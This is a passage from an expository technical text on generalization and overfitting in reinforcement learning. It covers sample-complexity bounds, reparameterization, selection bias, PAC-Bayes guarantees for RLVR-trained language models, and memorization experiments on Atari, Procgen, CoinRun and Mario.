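3. To evaluate a policy, run it once on each scenario, using $p_1$ for the first move, $p_2$ for the second and so on, and average the $n$ returns.
4. Search for the policy with the highest average, using the same scenarios for every policy.

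If a scenario begins 0.62, 0.05, 0.71, the second move fails whichever way the agent is going. Two policies may walk through different parts of the maze on this scenario, but they meet the same sequence of luck. The policy still determines the episode, but it no longer has any influence on the distribution of what the researcher samples. With $\xi$ for a scenario and $\tau(\xi,\pi)$ for the episode that results when policy $\pi$ meets it, the learning problem becomes

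$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,[R(\tau(\xi,\pi))],$$

which has the supervised form. The scenario takes the place of the photograph, and the policy appears only inside the brackets. This rewriting is called reparameterization.

A scenario stores $H$ numbers, while a tree stores about $2^H$ nodes. When the set of actions is finite, the theory of Kearns and colleagues also applies to scenarios. Ng and Jordan show that the number of scenarios needed is polynomial in the VC dimension, the desired precision and the effective length of an episode. With that many scenarios, all the policies' averages are within $\epsilon$ of their true values with high probability. The policy with the best average is then within $2\epsilon$ of the best policy in the class, since its average is at most $\epsilon$ too high and the best policy's average is at most $\epsilon$ too low.

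The test used a five-by-five grid with walls. The agent lost a point for every step until it reached the opposite corner, and one move in five went in a random direction. It could see only which neighbouring squares were walls, which gave eight possible observations and $4^8 = 65{,}536$ policies, few enough to try them all. In averages over 10,000 repetitions, surprisingly few scenarios were enough to find good policies, and the policies found approached the best in the class as the number of scenarios grew.

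The same theorem holds for deep networks but has little practical value. Networks that can fit a million random labels have such a large VC dimension that the theorem would require more scenarios than anyone will run.

### What continuous actions add

The counting argument requires policies that choose exactly the same action at every node and therefore get the same return. But when the action is continuous, such as the force on a handlebar, two policies may never choose exactly the same action, and nothing limits the number of different outcomes.

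Ng and Jordan show with a counterexample that a simple policy class does not by itself prevent overfitting to the sampled scenarios. The agent makes one decision, choosing from infinitely many actions, and every action returns +1 or −1 with equal probability. The policy class is simple because each policy always takes the same action, but the simulator uses its random number $p$ in a complicated way. Action $i$ returns −1 if $p$ lies in a set $U_i$ and +1 otherwise. Each $U_i$ is a collection of intervals with rational endpoints and a total length of one half, and every such collection corresponds to some action. For any finite list of random numbers, some $U_i$ contains none of them, so the policy that always takes action $i$ scores +1 on every scenario, although its expected return is 0. Adding scenarios doesn't help, because some action will also fit the longer list.

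An equally correct simulator could return −1 whenever $p \le 0.5$, regardless of the action. All policies would then get the same score on a given set of scenarios, and this score would approach 0 as scenarios were added. So the capacity to fit noise depends on both the policies and the simulator. Ng and Jordan checked this in their grid by scrambling each random number differently for every state-action pair before the simulator used it. The transition probabilities stayed the same, but the search found somewhat worse policies.

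For continuous actions, their theorem therefore also requires the dynamics, meaning how the state evolves under the policies in the class, to have low complexity and be Lipschitz continuous. This means that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The reward must be Lipschitz continuous as well. They applied the method to a simulated bicycle that the agent had to ride to a goal one kilometre away by turning the handlebars and shifting its weight. Thirty scenarios were enough for the agent to learn this. They ran the training ten times and tested each resulting policy on 50 new rides. The longest of these 500 rides was about 1.07 km, while earlier researchers had reported routes of about 7 km with the same simulator. The agent also received extra rewards for progress towards the goal, so not all of the improvement is due to the scenarios.

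Wang and colleagues extended the approach to policies with many parameters, such as neural networks. Their bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures the extent to which some policy in the class can score high on scenarios randomly marked plus and low on those marked minus. This measure is about as close as the theory comes to the random-label experiment.

To limit this quantity, they assume smoothness in three places: the transitions, the policy and the reward. Suppose that the state is slightly off. Its displacement affects the next state directly, by a factor of at most $L_{t1}$. It also changes the action by a factor of at most $L_{\pi}$, and the changed action affects the next state by a factor of at most $L_{t2}$. Over one step, the displacement can thus grow by

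$$\nu = L_{t1} + L_{t2}L_{\pi}.$$

Small differences die out if $\nu$ is below 1, but if $\nu$ is 1.1, a difference can grow about 200,000-fold over 128 steps. The bound on the generalization gap contains a sum of such powers, multiplied by the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of episodes. For long episodes in an unstable system, the bound quickly exceeds the whole range of possible returns and is then called vacuous, because it rules nothing out.

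The simulations match the direction of the theory's predictions better than their size. They used small networks trained on 128 fixed lists of random numbers and tested on 128 new ones. Making the policy smoother cut its measured sensitivity by a factor of about 67, but reduced the generalization gap only from 0.55 to 0.47. Increasing the number of parameters from 66,000 to 1.1 million roughly doubled the gap, from 0.20 to 0.42, while the bound would have allowed a fourfold increase.

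The same framework gives a formula for the split between intrinsic error (from a finite sample) and external error (from distribution shift). Let $\mathcal{D}'_\pi$ be the distribution of episodes in the test environment. The gap between the average training return and the expected test return is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\tau_i) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_\pi}[R]}_{\text{intrinsic error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'_\pi}[R]}_{\text{external error}}.$$

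Smoothness limits the external error if the test environment differs only slightly. Where the difference lies matters a great deal, because a changed starting state disturbs an episode once, while a changed transition rule disturbs it at every step. In the simulations, shifting the starting state by up to 1,000 units kept the gap between 0.48 and 0.66, whereas shifting the transitions by the same amounts raised it from 11 to 73,300.

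These results don't cover all of reinforcement learning. An environment with discrete states, such as the maze, has no smooth transitions, since the agent either moves to the next cell or stays put. One can still reparameterize it, but the smoothness bound does not apply. Wang and colleagues also restrict their analysis to agents that learn from episodes of their current policy, not from older recordings.

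### The optimism of selection

Training scores are not just uncertain. On average, they are too high. Let $\hat{J}(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ in the training environments, and let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy for which this average is highest. The highest training average is at least as large as the training average of any particular policy, so its expected value is at least that policy's expected return. This is true of the best policy as well, which gives

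$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi \hat{J}(\pi)\big] \;\ge\; \max_\pi J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,[J(\hat{\pi})].$$

The left side is the expected training score of the learner's chosen policy, and the right side is that policy's expected return in new environments.

The smallest example has two policies. In each environment, each policy independently gets a return of +1 or −1 with equal chance, so both have an expected return of 0. The learner tries both in a single environment and selects the better one. In three cases out of four, at least one policy gets +1, so the selected policy's average training return is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. In a new environment, its average return is 0. With ten policies and one training environment, the average training return would be 0.998. With two policies and 100 training environments, it would be only about 0.06.

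Neither policy adapted to the training environment, so the gap comes entirely from choosing between them. The example also depends on the two returns being independent. If both policies always had the same luck, the winner's score would average 0 and there would be no optimism. Shared luck is probably why Ng and Jordan got better results with the plain simulator than with the scrambled one. In the plain version, a bad draw tends to lower all policies' scores alike, so it doesn't affect their ranking much.

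In robotics, Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, took up the idea under the name "simulation optimization bias". They trained a simulated robot arm to balance a ball in the middle of a plate, using many simulators with randomly drawn masses, friction coefficients and delays. Their formula for the bias, however, is

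$$G(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi),$$

which is the regret of the policy and not the excess of its training score. In the two-policy example, $G$ is 0, because no policy can do better than 0, while the training score is too high by 0.5. As Muratore and colleagues mention, specialists in optimization already had a name for their quantity, the "optimality gap", and it is the clearer one.

Muratore and colleagues use the relation between these two quantities in their training procedure. They train a candidate policy on one set of simulators. Then they train several reference policies, each on a fresh set, and compare the candidate with each reference policy on that reference policy's set. If the reference policies are optimal on their own sets, their average advantage over the candidate estimates the optimism of selection plus the candidate's regret. Neither part can be negative, so the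 sum is a cautious estimate of the regret. If an upper confidence limit on this advantage exceeds a chosen threshold, training starts again with more simulators.

This caution requires more data, because with ten reference policies and sets of equal size, only one simulator in eleven contributes to the policy that the robot will use. The guarantee is also approximate, since training finds good policies but not provably optimal ones, and some reference policies did worse than the candidate on their own simulators. Muratore and colleagues counted those differences as zero. For one policy, the upper limit was 55 points, on a scale where they call a return above 350 excellent. The limit applies to new simulators from the same distribution and does not measure how well that distribution matches a real robot.

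### A guarantee for language models

For a long time, bounds of this kind were vacuous for any network of practical size. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives informative bounds for a language model with four billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Here the policy is the model, and an episode is one prompt and the model's answer.

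Such a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes. Zhu and colleagues reparameterize these draws with a method that Wang and colleagues had used for states. They add independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to the model's score for every possible token and take the token with the highest total, which selects each token with exactly the probability the model computed. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so an answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model.

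The theorem belongs to the PAC-Bayes family, in which the margin for a policy depends on how much probability the researcher assigned to it before training. Zhu and colleagues give more probability to policies with shorter descriptions. Let $h$ be the change that training makes to the original model, $C$ the length of its description in bits, $n$ the number of training prompts, $k$ the number of answers per prompt and $\Delta$ the width of the reward range. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

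$$J(h) \;\ge\; \hat{J}(h) - \Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This again uses the union bound. There are $2^C$ descriptions of $C$ bits, and the logarithm of $2^C$ is $C \ln 2$. Shorter descriptions now get larger shares of the failure probability, which was previously split equally.

The factor in front of the root combines two errors. The 1 is what Zhu and colleagues call the extrinsic error, which comes from having only $n$ prompts. The $1/\sqrt{k}$ is what they call the intrinsic error, which comes from having only $k$ answers per prompt. A prompt corresponds to a level of the maze, and the randomness in the answers corresponds to the slips, except that it comes from the policy rather than the environment. Answers are easy to generate, so researchers can make the intrinsic error as small as they like, but reducing the extrinsic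 error requires more prompts.

Zhu and colleagues' terms are easily confused with those of Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues use "external error" to mean distribution shift, while Zhu and colleagues use "extrinsic error" to mean sampling error over prompts from an unchanged distribution. Both of the errors Zhu and colleagues define would count as intrinsic under Wang and colleagues' definition.

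Since $C$ dominates the margin, the main task is to make the description short. Zhu and colleagues first use ordinary RLVR to train a "teacher" with a large number of adjustable parameters. A "student", which starts from the same original model, then writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token. The student can adjust only 16 numbers in each of 249 places, or 3,984 in all. After Zhu and colleagues round each of these to one of five values and compress the result, the entire effect of training fits into less than a kilobyte. The theorem allows this indirect method because the margin depends on the description of the final model and not on how the researchers found it.

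The table gives the data for the four subjects, with margins at 95% confidence. The margins use the formula with 64 answers per prompt and include 2.2 percentage points because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts instead of all of them.

| Subject | Prompts | Description (bits) | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
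| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies are within 6 to 11 points of the students' measured accuracies, and they exceed the accuracy of the original model by 9 to 51 points. The theorem allows only a 5% probability that the improvement on new prompts from the same source is a statistical accident. Without compression, there would be no guarantee. The teachers' descriptions were on average 14,796 times as long as the students', and a description that long for mathematics would give a margin of more than 9 on accuracy, which ranges only from 0 to 1. When Zhu and colleagues left out the teacher and trained the small set of numbers directly by RLVR, the bounds were 15% lower on average.

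The guarantee covers only the students, which retain 84 to 97% of the teachers' accuracy, although a company would rather use the teachers. Zhu and colleagues' second theorem gives a simpler guarantee, which applies when the test prompts played no part in producing the model. Its formula does not include the description length. With 4,096 such prompts and 64 answers to each, the margin is about 2.4 points for any model, compressed or not. They present this for test prompts from a different subject, but the proof works equally well for prompts held back from the same source. A held-out test set is therefore an easier and more precise way to certify a model. The compression bound adds an explanation of why a model is accurate. A change of less than a kilobyte cannot store the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems, so high accuracy on them has to come from something the problems share.

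### Exploration and fresh episodes

All these theorems concern the accuracy of a policy's score, not how an agent finds a policy with a high score. Suppose a lock opens after one particular sequence of ten moves, with four possible moves each time, and the agent gets a reward only when the lock opens. Nothing here is random, so one scenario gives the exact return of every policy, and the generalization gap is zero. An agent that has to discover the sequence may still need about a million attempts. Kearns and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that the bound for the method that became PEGASUS limits the number of random vectors, not the number of calls to the simulator.

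Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, study the cost of the search itself. With $A$ actions, $S$ states and $H$ steps, there are classes of policies for which any learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\;|\Pi|,\;SA\}}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples to get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy in the class, even with a simulator that it can query in any state. A small maze is easy because $SA$ is small. With camera images as states, $SA$ is astronomically large, and the learner has to try either most of the policies or most of the action sequences.

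If the agent acts entirely at random, we can reuse its experience to evaluate different policies without controlling the random numbers. For each policy, we use only the episodes in which the random actions happened to match the policy's choices. The number of episodes required again grows only logarithmically with $|\Pi|$, but with four actions and ten steps, only about one episode in a million matches a given policy. In general, the number required is proportional to $A^H \ln|\Pi|$, so it grows exponentially with the number of steps $H$, as the trajectory tree does.

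In supervised classification with two labels, a class of functions can be learned if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Jia and colleagues looked for a similar quantity in reinforcement learning. They define the spanning capacity of a class of policies as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can together reach at any one step, in any deterministic environment. If the learner has a simulator that it can query in any state, the spanning capacity determines how much data it needs, up to factors that depend on $H$ and $\ln|\Pi|$. A small spanning capacity is not enough if the learner has to play every episode from the beginning. Jia and colleagues construct a class with a small spanning capacity that such a learner cannot learn with any polynomial number of episodes. Supervised learning has no analogue of this difference, because a supervised learner does not have to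 take actions to reach its examples.

The theorems also assume that the learner reuses a fixed sample. PEGASUS does this, but most deep reinforcement learning draws new random numbers for every episode. If the levels are also new each time, as they were for the CoinRun agent with an unlimited supply, every batch of episodes is a fair test of the policy that produced it, because that policy was fixed before the batch was drawn. The margin for a single policy then applies, which is 0.043 for 1,000 episodes, however many parameters the network has. The estimate can still be too optimistic if the policy is selected by its score. A researcher who saves 1,000 versions of the policy during training and keeps the one with the best batch needs a margin of 0.073.

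Sampling theory is therefore most useful when the learner often returns to something finite in training, like the 500 levels of a Procgen game. The experiments of Zhu and colleagues are a fairly easy test in this respect. Each training run had 200 steps of 64 prompts, so teacher and student together used at most 25,600 prompts, less than 6% of even the smallest dataset. Most of the 4,096 prompts the researchers used to measure accuracy were new to the model, so it had little opportunity to overfit to them.

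## Memorization, and how many training levels prevent it

An agent that trains repeatedly on the same few hundred levels has many chances to memorize them. The simplest form of memorization occurs in games that never vary.

### A stored sequence of moves

The Atari 2600 games console had no source of random numbers, and neither did the original Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers use to train agents on Atari games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that each game starts in the same state and that the same moves always have the same outcome. An agent can therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence of moves and repeating it, without using any information from the screen.

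Some of these researchers had written a program, the Brute, that does almost exactly this. It keeps a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried, along with the screens and rewards that followed. Because the game is deterministic, trying a sequence once is enough to learn how much reward it earns. The Brute replays the best sequence so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. This resembles the trajectory trees of Kearns and colleagues, but the Brute needs only one tree because an Atari game has no randomness to average out.

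In an early comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues wanted a test that separates such programs from agents that react to what they see. Their solution, sticky actions, makes the console sometimes repeat its previous move instead of carrying out the agent's new one. If $a_t$ is the move that the agent chooses at step $t$ and $A_t$ is the move that the console executes, then

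$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma.\end{cases}$$

They use $\varsigma = 0.25$. A stored sequence that switches between moves 20 times then has a 0.3% chance ($0.75^{20}$) of running on schedule. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each move from the last few screens. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes after 50 million frames of play.

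| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost more than 60% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning research, reports that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and its successor Rainbow but left Rainbow ahead. The framework uses sticky actions by default.

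An older remedy was to vary the starting point, either by pressing no buttons for a random number of frames or by letting the agent take over partway through a human player's game. This does not stop methods like the Brute, because the game is still deterministic after the start and a program can store one sequence of actions for each starting point. In Freeway, waiting at the start has no effect.

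In their Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues argue that sticky actions are a superficial remedy too, because agents still encounter nearly identical states. They imitated the Atari setup by putting Procgen levels in a fixed order. Agents began on the first level, moved on when they succeeded and returned to the first level when they failed. In most games, they became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the 20th. When Cobbe and colleagues then presented levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked across levels in general.

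### Random rewards in place of random labels

The agents in that experiment did look at the screen, so they may have memorized something more complicated than a sequence of moves. An agent has no labels to randomize, so researchers randomize its rewards to measure how much it can memorize. If a level's rewards are random but stay the same each time the agent plays it, the agent can learn by trial and error what is rewarded there, but nothing it learns will help in a new level.

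Zhang, Ballas and Pineau tried this with Cartpole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They divided the range of states into three equal bins. In each bin, with probability $p$, they multiplied the reward by a random number between −1 and 1. These multipliers differed between training seeds but stayed the same whenever the agent replayed a seed. The researchers trained agents on the altered rewards and tested them on the original ones.

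With one training seed, the agent learned the altered rewards, most visibly when $p$ was 0.5 or 1. With 100 seeds, it learned the true reward instead, until its performance collapsed at $p = 1$. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau conclude that the network lacked the capacity to memorize so many random rewards. But 100 seeds with three bins each make only 300 numbers, which is very little for a neural network. A likelier reason is that the agent could not tell the seeds apart. It saw only the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole, and after a few moves these look much the same whatever the seed. The average multiplier over many seeds is

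$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot 0 = 1-p,$$

so an agent that can't distinguish seeds faces, on average, the true reward scaled down by this factor. At $p = 0.5$, the reward is half as large but favours the same behaviour. At $p = 1$, nothing is left of it. A network with unlimited capacity would show the same results. To memorize a training instance, an agent must be able to recognize it.

Cartpole is also a fairly easy test because, as the researchers note, a policy that finds any positive reward and prolongs the episode to collect more will also do well on the original task. But they saw a similar pattern in Thrower, the ball-throwing task, where agents easily memorized random rewards with one seed and struggled much more with 100.

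Their digit task, in which an agent uncovers a handwritten digit and names it, is closer to supervised learning. The reward depends on a label, so the researchers could randomize the labels themselves. Each image is also easy to recognize. With 10,000 training images, the agent memorized all the random labels, but only after the researchers replaced its network with ResNet-18, a larger 18-layer image-recognition network. Performance on new images fell as the share of random labels rose.

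*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) reports the most thorough experiment of this kind. Agents moved through mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The level number determined the layout, and the best possible return was 2.1 in every maze. In the randomized version, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training levels with probability $p$. Each level kept the same rewards whenever the agent returned to it. At $p = 0.5$, an object's appearance did not indicate whether its reward in a training level was positive or negative. The test levels kept their normal rewards. The table shows returns in the simplest type of maze for agents with a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in an image.

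| Training levels | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Random signs: training | Random signs: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The agents memorized up to 1,000 levels of pure noise almost perfectly, much as networks can fit random labels on CIFAR-10. With normal rewards, their training returns were identical, but their test returns ranged from about that of an untrained agent (negative, because of a penalty for running out of time) to the maximum. It was therefore impossible to tell from the training return alone whether an agent had learned to play or had memorized its levels.

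When the sign of one reward in five was flipped at random, agents trained on 1,000 maze levels scored 2.0 in training and 1.1 on new levels. Agents trained on 10,000 levels scored 1.6 in training and 1.5 on new levels. With more levels, the agents apparently could no longer memorize all the flipped signs, so they did better on new levels.

A network that could memorize its training levels may learn an easy pattern instead, if one is available. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also trained a larger convolutional network and a fully connected one, which has no built-in tendency to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. The larger convolutional network fit 10,000 levels with random signs better, with a training return of 1.6 against 1.3. It also did better in new mazes after training on 1,000 normal levels, scoring 2.0 against 1.6. In the normal mazes, an object's value does not depend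 on its position, which suits a convolutional network.

### Whether added randomness helps

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also used the mazes to test whether sticky actions can detect memorization in agents that respond to what they observe. They trained agents without added randomness, then tested them in the same mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Agents that did badly in new mazes still scored high in this test. With sticky actions, an agent trained on 10 levels scored almost the same as one trained on 10,000.

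This makes sense, because a sticky action puts the agent one cell away from where its chosen move would have taken it, in a maze it has memorized. The Brute can't recover because it has no branch for the new situation. A neural network maps similar positions to similar moves, so its agent walks back. The network can memorize where everything is in a particular maze without memorizing a route.

Adding the same randomness during training did not prevent memorization either. Random starting positions improved test returns a little, and adding sticky actions as well changed almost nothing. Agents trained with either or both still fitted mazes with random rewards almost perfectly.

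Results on CoinRun were more favourable. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels, replacing some of the agents' moves with random ones in some runs and rewarding the policy for staying unpredictable in others. Both methods raised scores on new levels more than any of the standard regularization methods from supervised learning that they tried, such as dropout and penalties on large weights.

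The two findings are compatible. In CoinRun, randomness made the agents generalize better but did not eliminate the generalization gap. The maze experiments show that agents can still memorize levels despite the randomness, though they may have memorized fewer than they would have without it. Cobbe and colleagues also expected the benefit of randomness to vary a lot between environments. Sticky actions are clearly limited as a test for memorization, however, because a good score with them rules out only the kind that the Brute relies on.

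### Counting levels

The more direct approach is to train on more levels until performance on new levels matches performance on the training levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found that simple control tasks need very few: about ten training seeds were enough in Acrobot, in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and about five in Thrower. But when they put five boxes in random places and told the agent which one to aim for, even 100 seeds left a gap between training and test performance. The form of the input also mattered. Cartpole agents overfit when they received images of the cart and pole, but not at all when they received four numbers instead.

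Video games need many more training levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a simple version of *Zelda*, in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door without being killed. An agent trained only on the first of five human-designed levels scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On the last level it scored −0.58, while an agent that moved at random scored 0.18. They also trained agents only on the last level, then tested both kinds of agent on the four human-designed levels they hadn't trained on and on two sets of generated levels. The trained agents did worse than random play in 7 of these 12 comparisons. Training on four levels instead of one raised the score on the fifth to 1.91.

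The researchers then generated a new level for every episode. After 100 million steps, these agents scored 4.38 out of a maximum of 6.87 on new levels from the generator. On the last human-designed level, they scored −0.29, which was still below random play. Justesen and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the generator. Distribution shift is a better term, because the agents had no finite set of levels to memorize and the human-designed levels come from a different distribution. The size of the shift depends on the game. In Solarfox, a game about collecting gems under fire, agents trained on generated levels did about as well on the human-designed ones.

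CoinRun made it possible to measure overfitting using training and test levels from the same generator. With a small convolutional network, Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels and some even at 16,000. The deeper IMPALA network did better on new levels at every training set size.

Procgen extended the measurement to 16 games and to training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all the games, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately made the standard training set too small, at 500 levels, because agents begin to generalize near that size and better methods therefore have room to show an improvement.

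The number of training levels needed to prevent memorization therefore depends on the task, what the agent sees and its network, and probably also on the length of training. In the mazes, some agents with few training levels improved on new levels at first, then got worse as training continued.

### Why the training score can rise

In reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised learning, the training score can rise as the training set grows. This happened in many Procgen games and in a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over platforms.

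Cobbe and colleagues suggest an implicit curriculum as the reason. Easier levels could teach an agent skills it needs in harder ones. For example, if a level requires an agent to jump over three monsters before it gets any reward, random exploration may never succeed. An agent that has learned to jump over one monster in an easier level has a much better chance. Adding levels gives the agent more to remember, but also more easy levels to learn from. The score rises if the second effect is stronger.

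Cobbe and colleagues did not isolate this effect, but other experiments support their explanation. Justesen and colleagues trained agents on Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers. One set of agents trained at the highest difficulty from the start and learned nothing in 40 million steps. Another set began with the easiest levels, and the difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. After training, these agents won 57% of new levels at the highest difficulty.

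Knowing an object's value in one random-reward maze doesn't help in another, so under this explanation the training return should fall as levels are added, as in supervised learning. It fell from 2.1 with 10 levels to 1.2 with 10,000. In the normal mazes, the agents reached the maximum return with every training set, so it could not rise with more levels.

A low training score on a small set of levels can therefore mean that the agent had too little variety to learn from, and adding levels may raise its score even on the original ones. Low training scores also make a small gap between training and test scores harder to interpret. In some Procgen games, the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both.

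### Clocks and clouds

An agent can also rely on something plainly visible on the screen that has nothing to do with playing well. Song and colleagues found an example in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where agents earned reward for moving to the right. They computed which parts of the image most influenced the agent, and these included the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. They then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached the same training return of 5,000.

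This works because the game is deterministic. If Sonic always gets to the same gap after 12 seconds, the agent can learn to jump when the timer reaches 12. An agent that relies mostly on the timer is following a schedule, much like the Brute, even though it is reacting to the screen. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average returns on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real, but it is only about 10%. Clouds and background textures also influenced the agent. They slide backwards as Sonic moves forward, so they track his progress too.

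Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. They define it for a family of levels that have the same states, transitions and rewards and differ only in what the agent sees. In level $\theta$, the observation of state $s$ is

$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

The function $f$ produces the part of the image that means the same in every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function $g_\theta$ produces the part that changes from level to level, such as the background, and $h$ combines the two. Since the underlying problem never changes, an agent that uses only $f$ has no generalization gap, so any gap must come from an agent's use of $g_\theta$.

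In the simplest case, the policy is linear and there is one training level. The policy can then read the state from $f$, from $g_\theta$, or from a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on $f$ and $1-\alpha$ on $g_\theta$. Every mixture gets exactly the same training return, so the reward does not favor $\alpha = 1$, the only value that is right for new levels. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent leaves some weight on the irrelevant part, $g_\theta$. In longer simulated problems, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

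They also used this setup for a memorization test that needs no random rewards. They hid $f$ and showed the agent only $g_\theta$, scrambled differently in each level. No part of the observation keeps its meaning from one level to another, so the agent can succeed only by learning each level's scrambling separately. On a linear control problem, the small network memorized 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA memorized two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorize even two. If the number of parameters determined how much a network can memorize, the larger networks would have memorized more levels.

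In CoinRun, the ranking is reversed, and the larger IMPALA network generalizes best. In the mazes, the larger convolutional network was better than the fully connected one at both memorizing and generalizing, so networks that are worse at memorizing don't always generalize better. Across these experiments, the training score did not predict the test score. Song and colleagues trained several image-recognition networks on 100 CoinRun levels, and AlexNet and Inception-ResNet both scored 10.0 on them. On new levels, AlexNet scored 3.0 and Inception-ResNet 6.5.

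### The same benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Agents still overfit to small sets of levels, although newer networks have reduced the gap between scores on training levels and new ones. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 easy levels each. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is roughly random play, most agents scored about 0.9 on their training levels, and the best agent scored 0.674 on new levels. It played the games at 112 by 112 pixels instead of the usual 64 by 64, and used a network that averages its features over the whole image before choosing a move.

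With that network, sharper images hardly changed the training score but substantially raised the score on new levels, most of all in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and Starpilot. Low image resolution therefore explained some of the poor generalization that had seemed to come from too few training levels. An agent that can't make out a small projectile can still learn what to do in 200 familiar scenes, but it can't learn how to respond to projectiles in general.

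Changes to the training objective can also help. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes a penalty that pushes the policy network towards simpler functions. When agents trained on 500 hard Procgen levels, the penalty raised final scores on new levels in three games and sped up learning in a fourth.

More training on the same levels may not improve performance on new ones. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* compares agents after 8 million and 25 million steps of training on 200 levels of the Procgen game Heist. The longer training raised the return on the training levels to 6.94, about twice what random play gets, but did not change the return on new levels.

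In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained *Super Mario Bros.* agents on up to 50,000 generated levels, the largest recent count, and tested them on 1,000 others. All agents earned reward for progress and for finishing the level. "Killers" got extra reward for defeating enemies, and "collectors" for picking up coins and other items. The table shows the percentage of new levels the agents won, meaning they finished the level at least once in ten attempts. The chance of winning on a single attempt is lower.

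| Training levels | Runner (no extra reward) | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

The three curves have different shapes even though the game and the network are the same. With more than 10,000 training levels, runners hardly improved, collectors kept improving, and killers got worse. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies takes more practice per level. All agents trained for the same number of steps, so those with 50,000 levels played each one a fifth as often as those with 10,000. The comparison covers new levels only, so it can't show how much of any shortfall came from memorization and how much from failing to learn the game.

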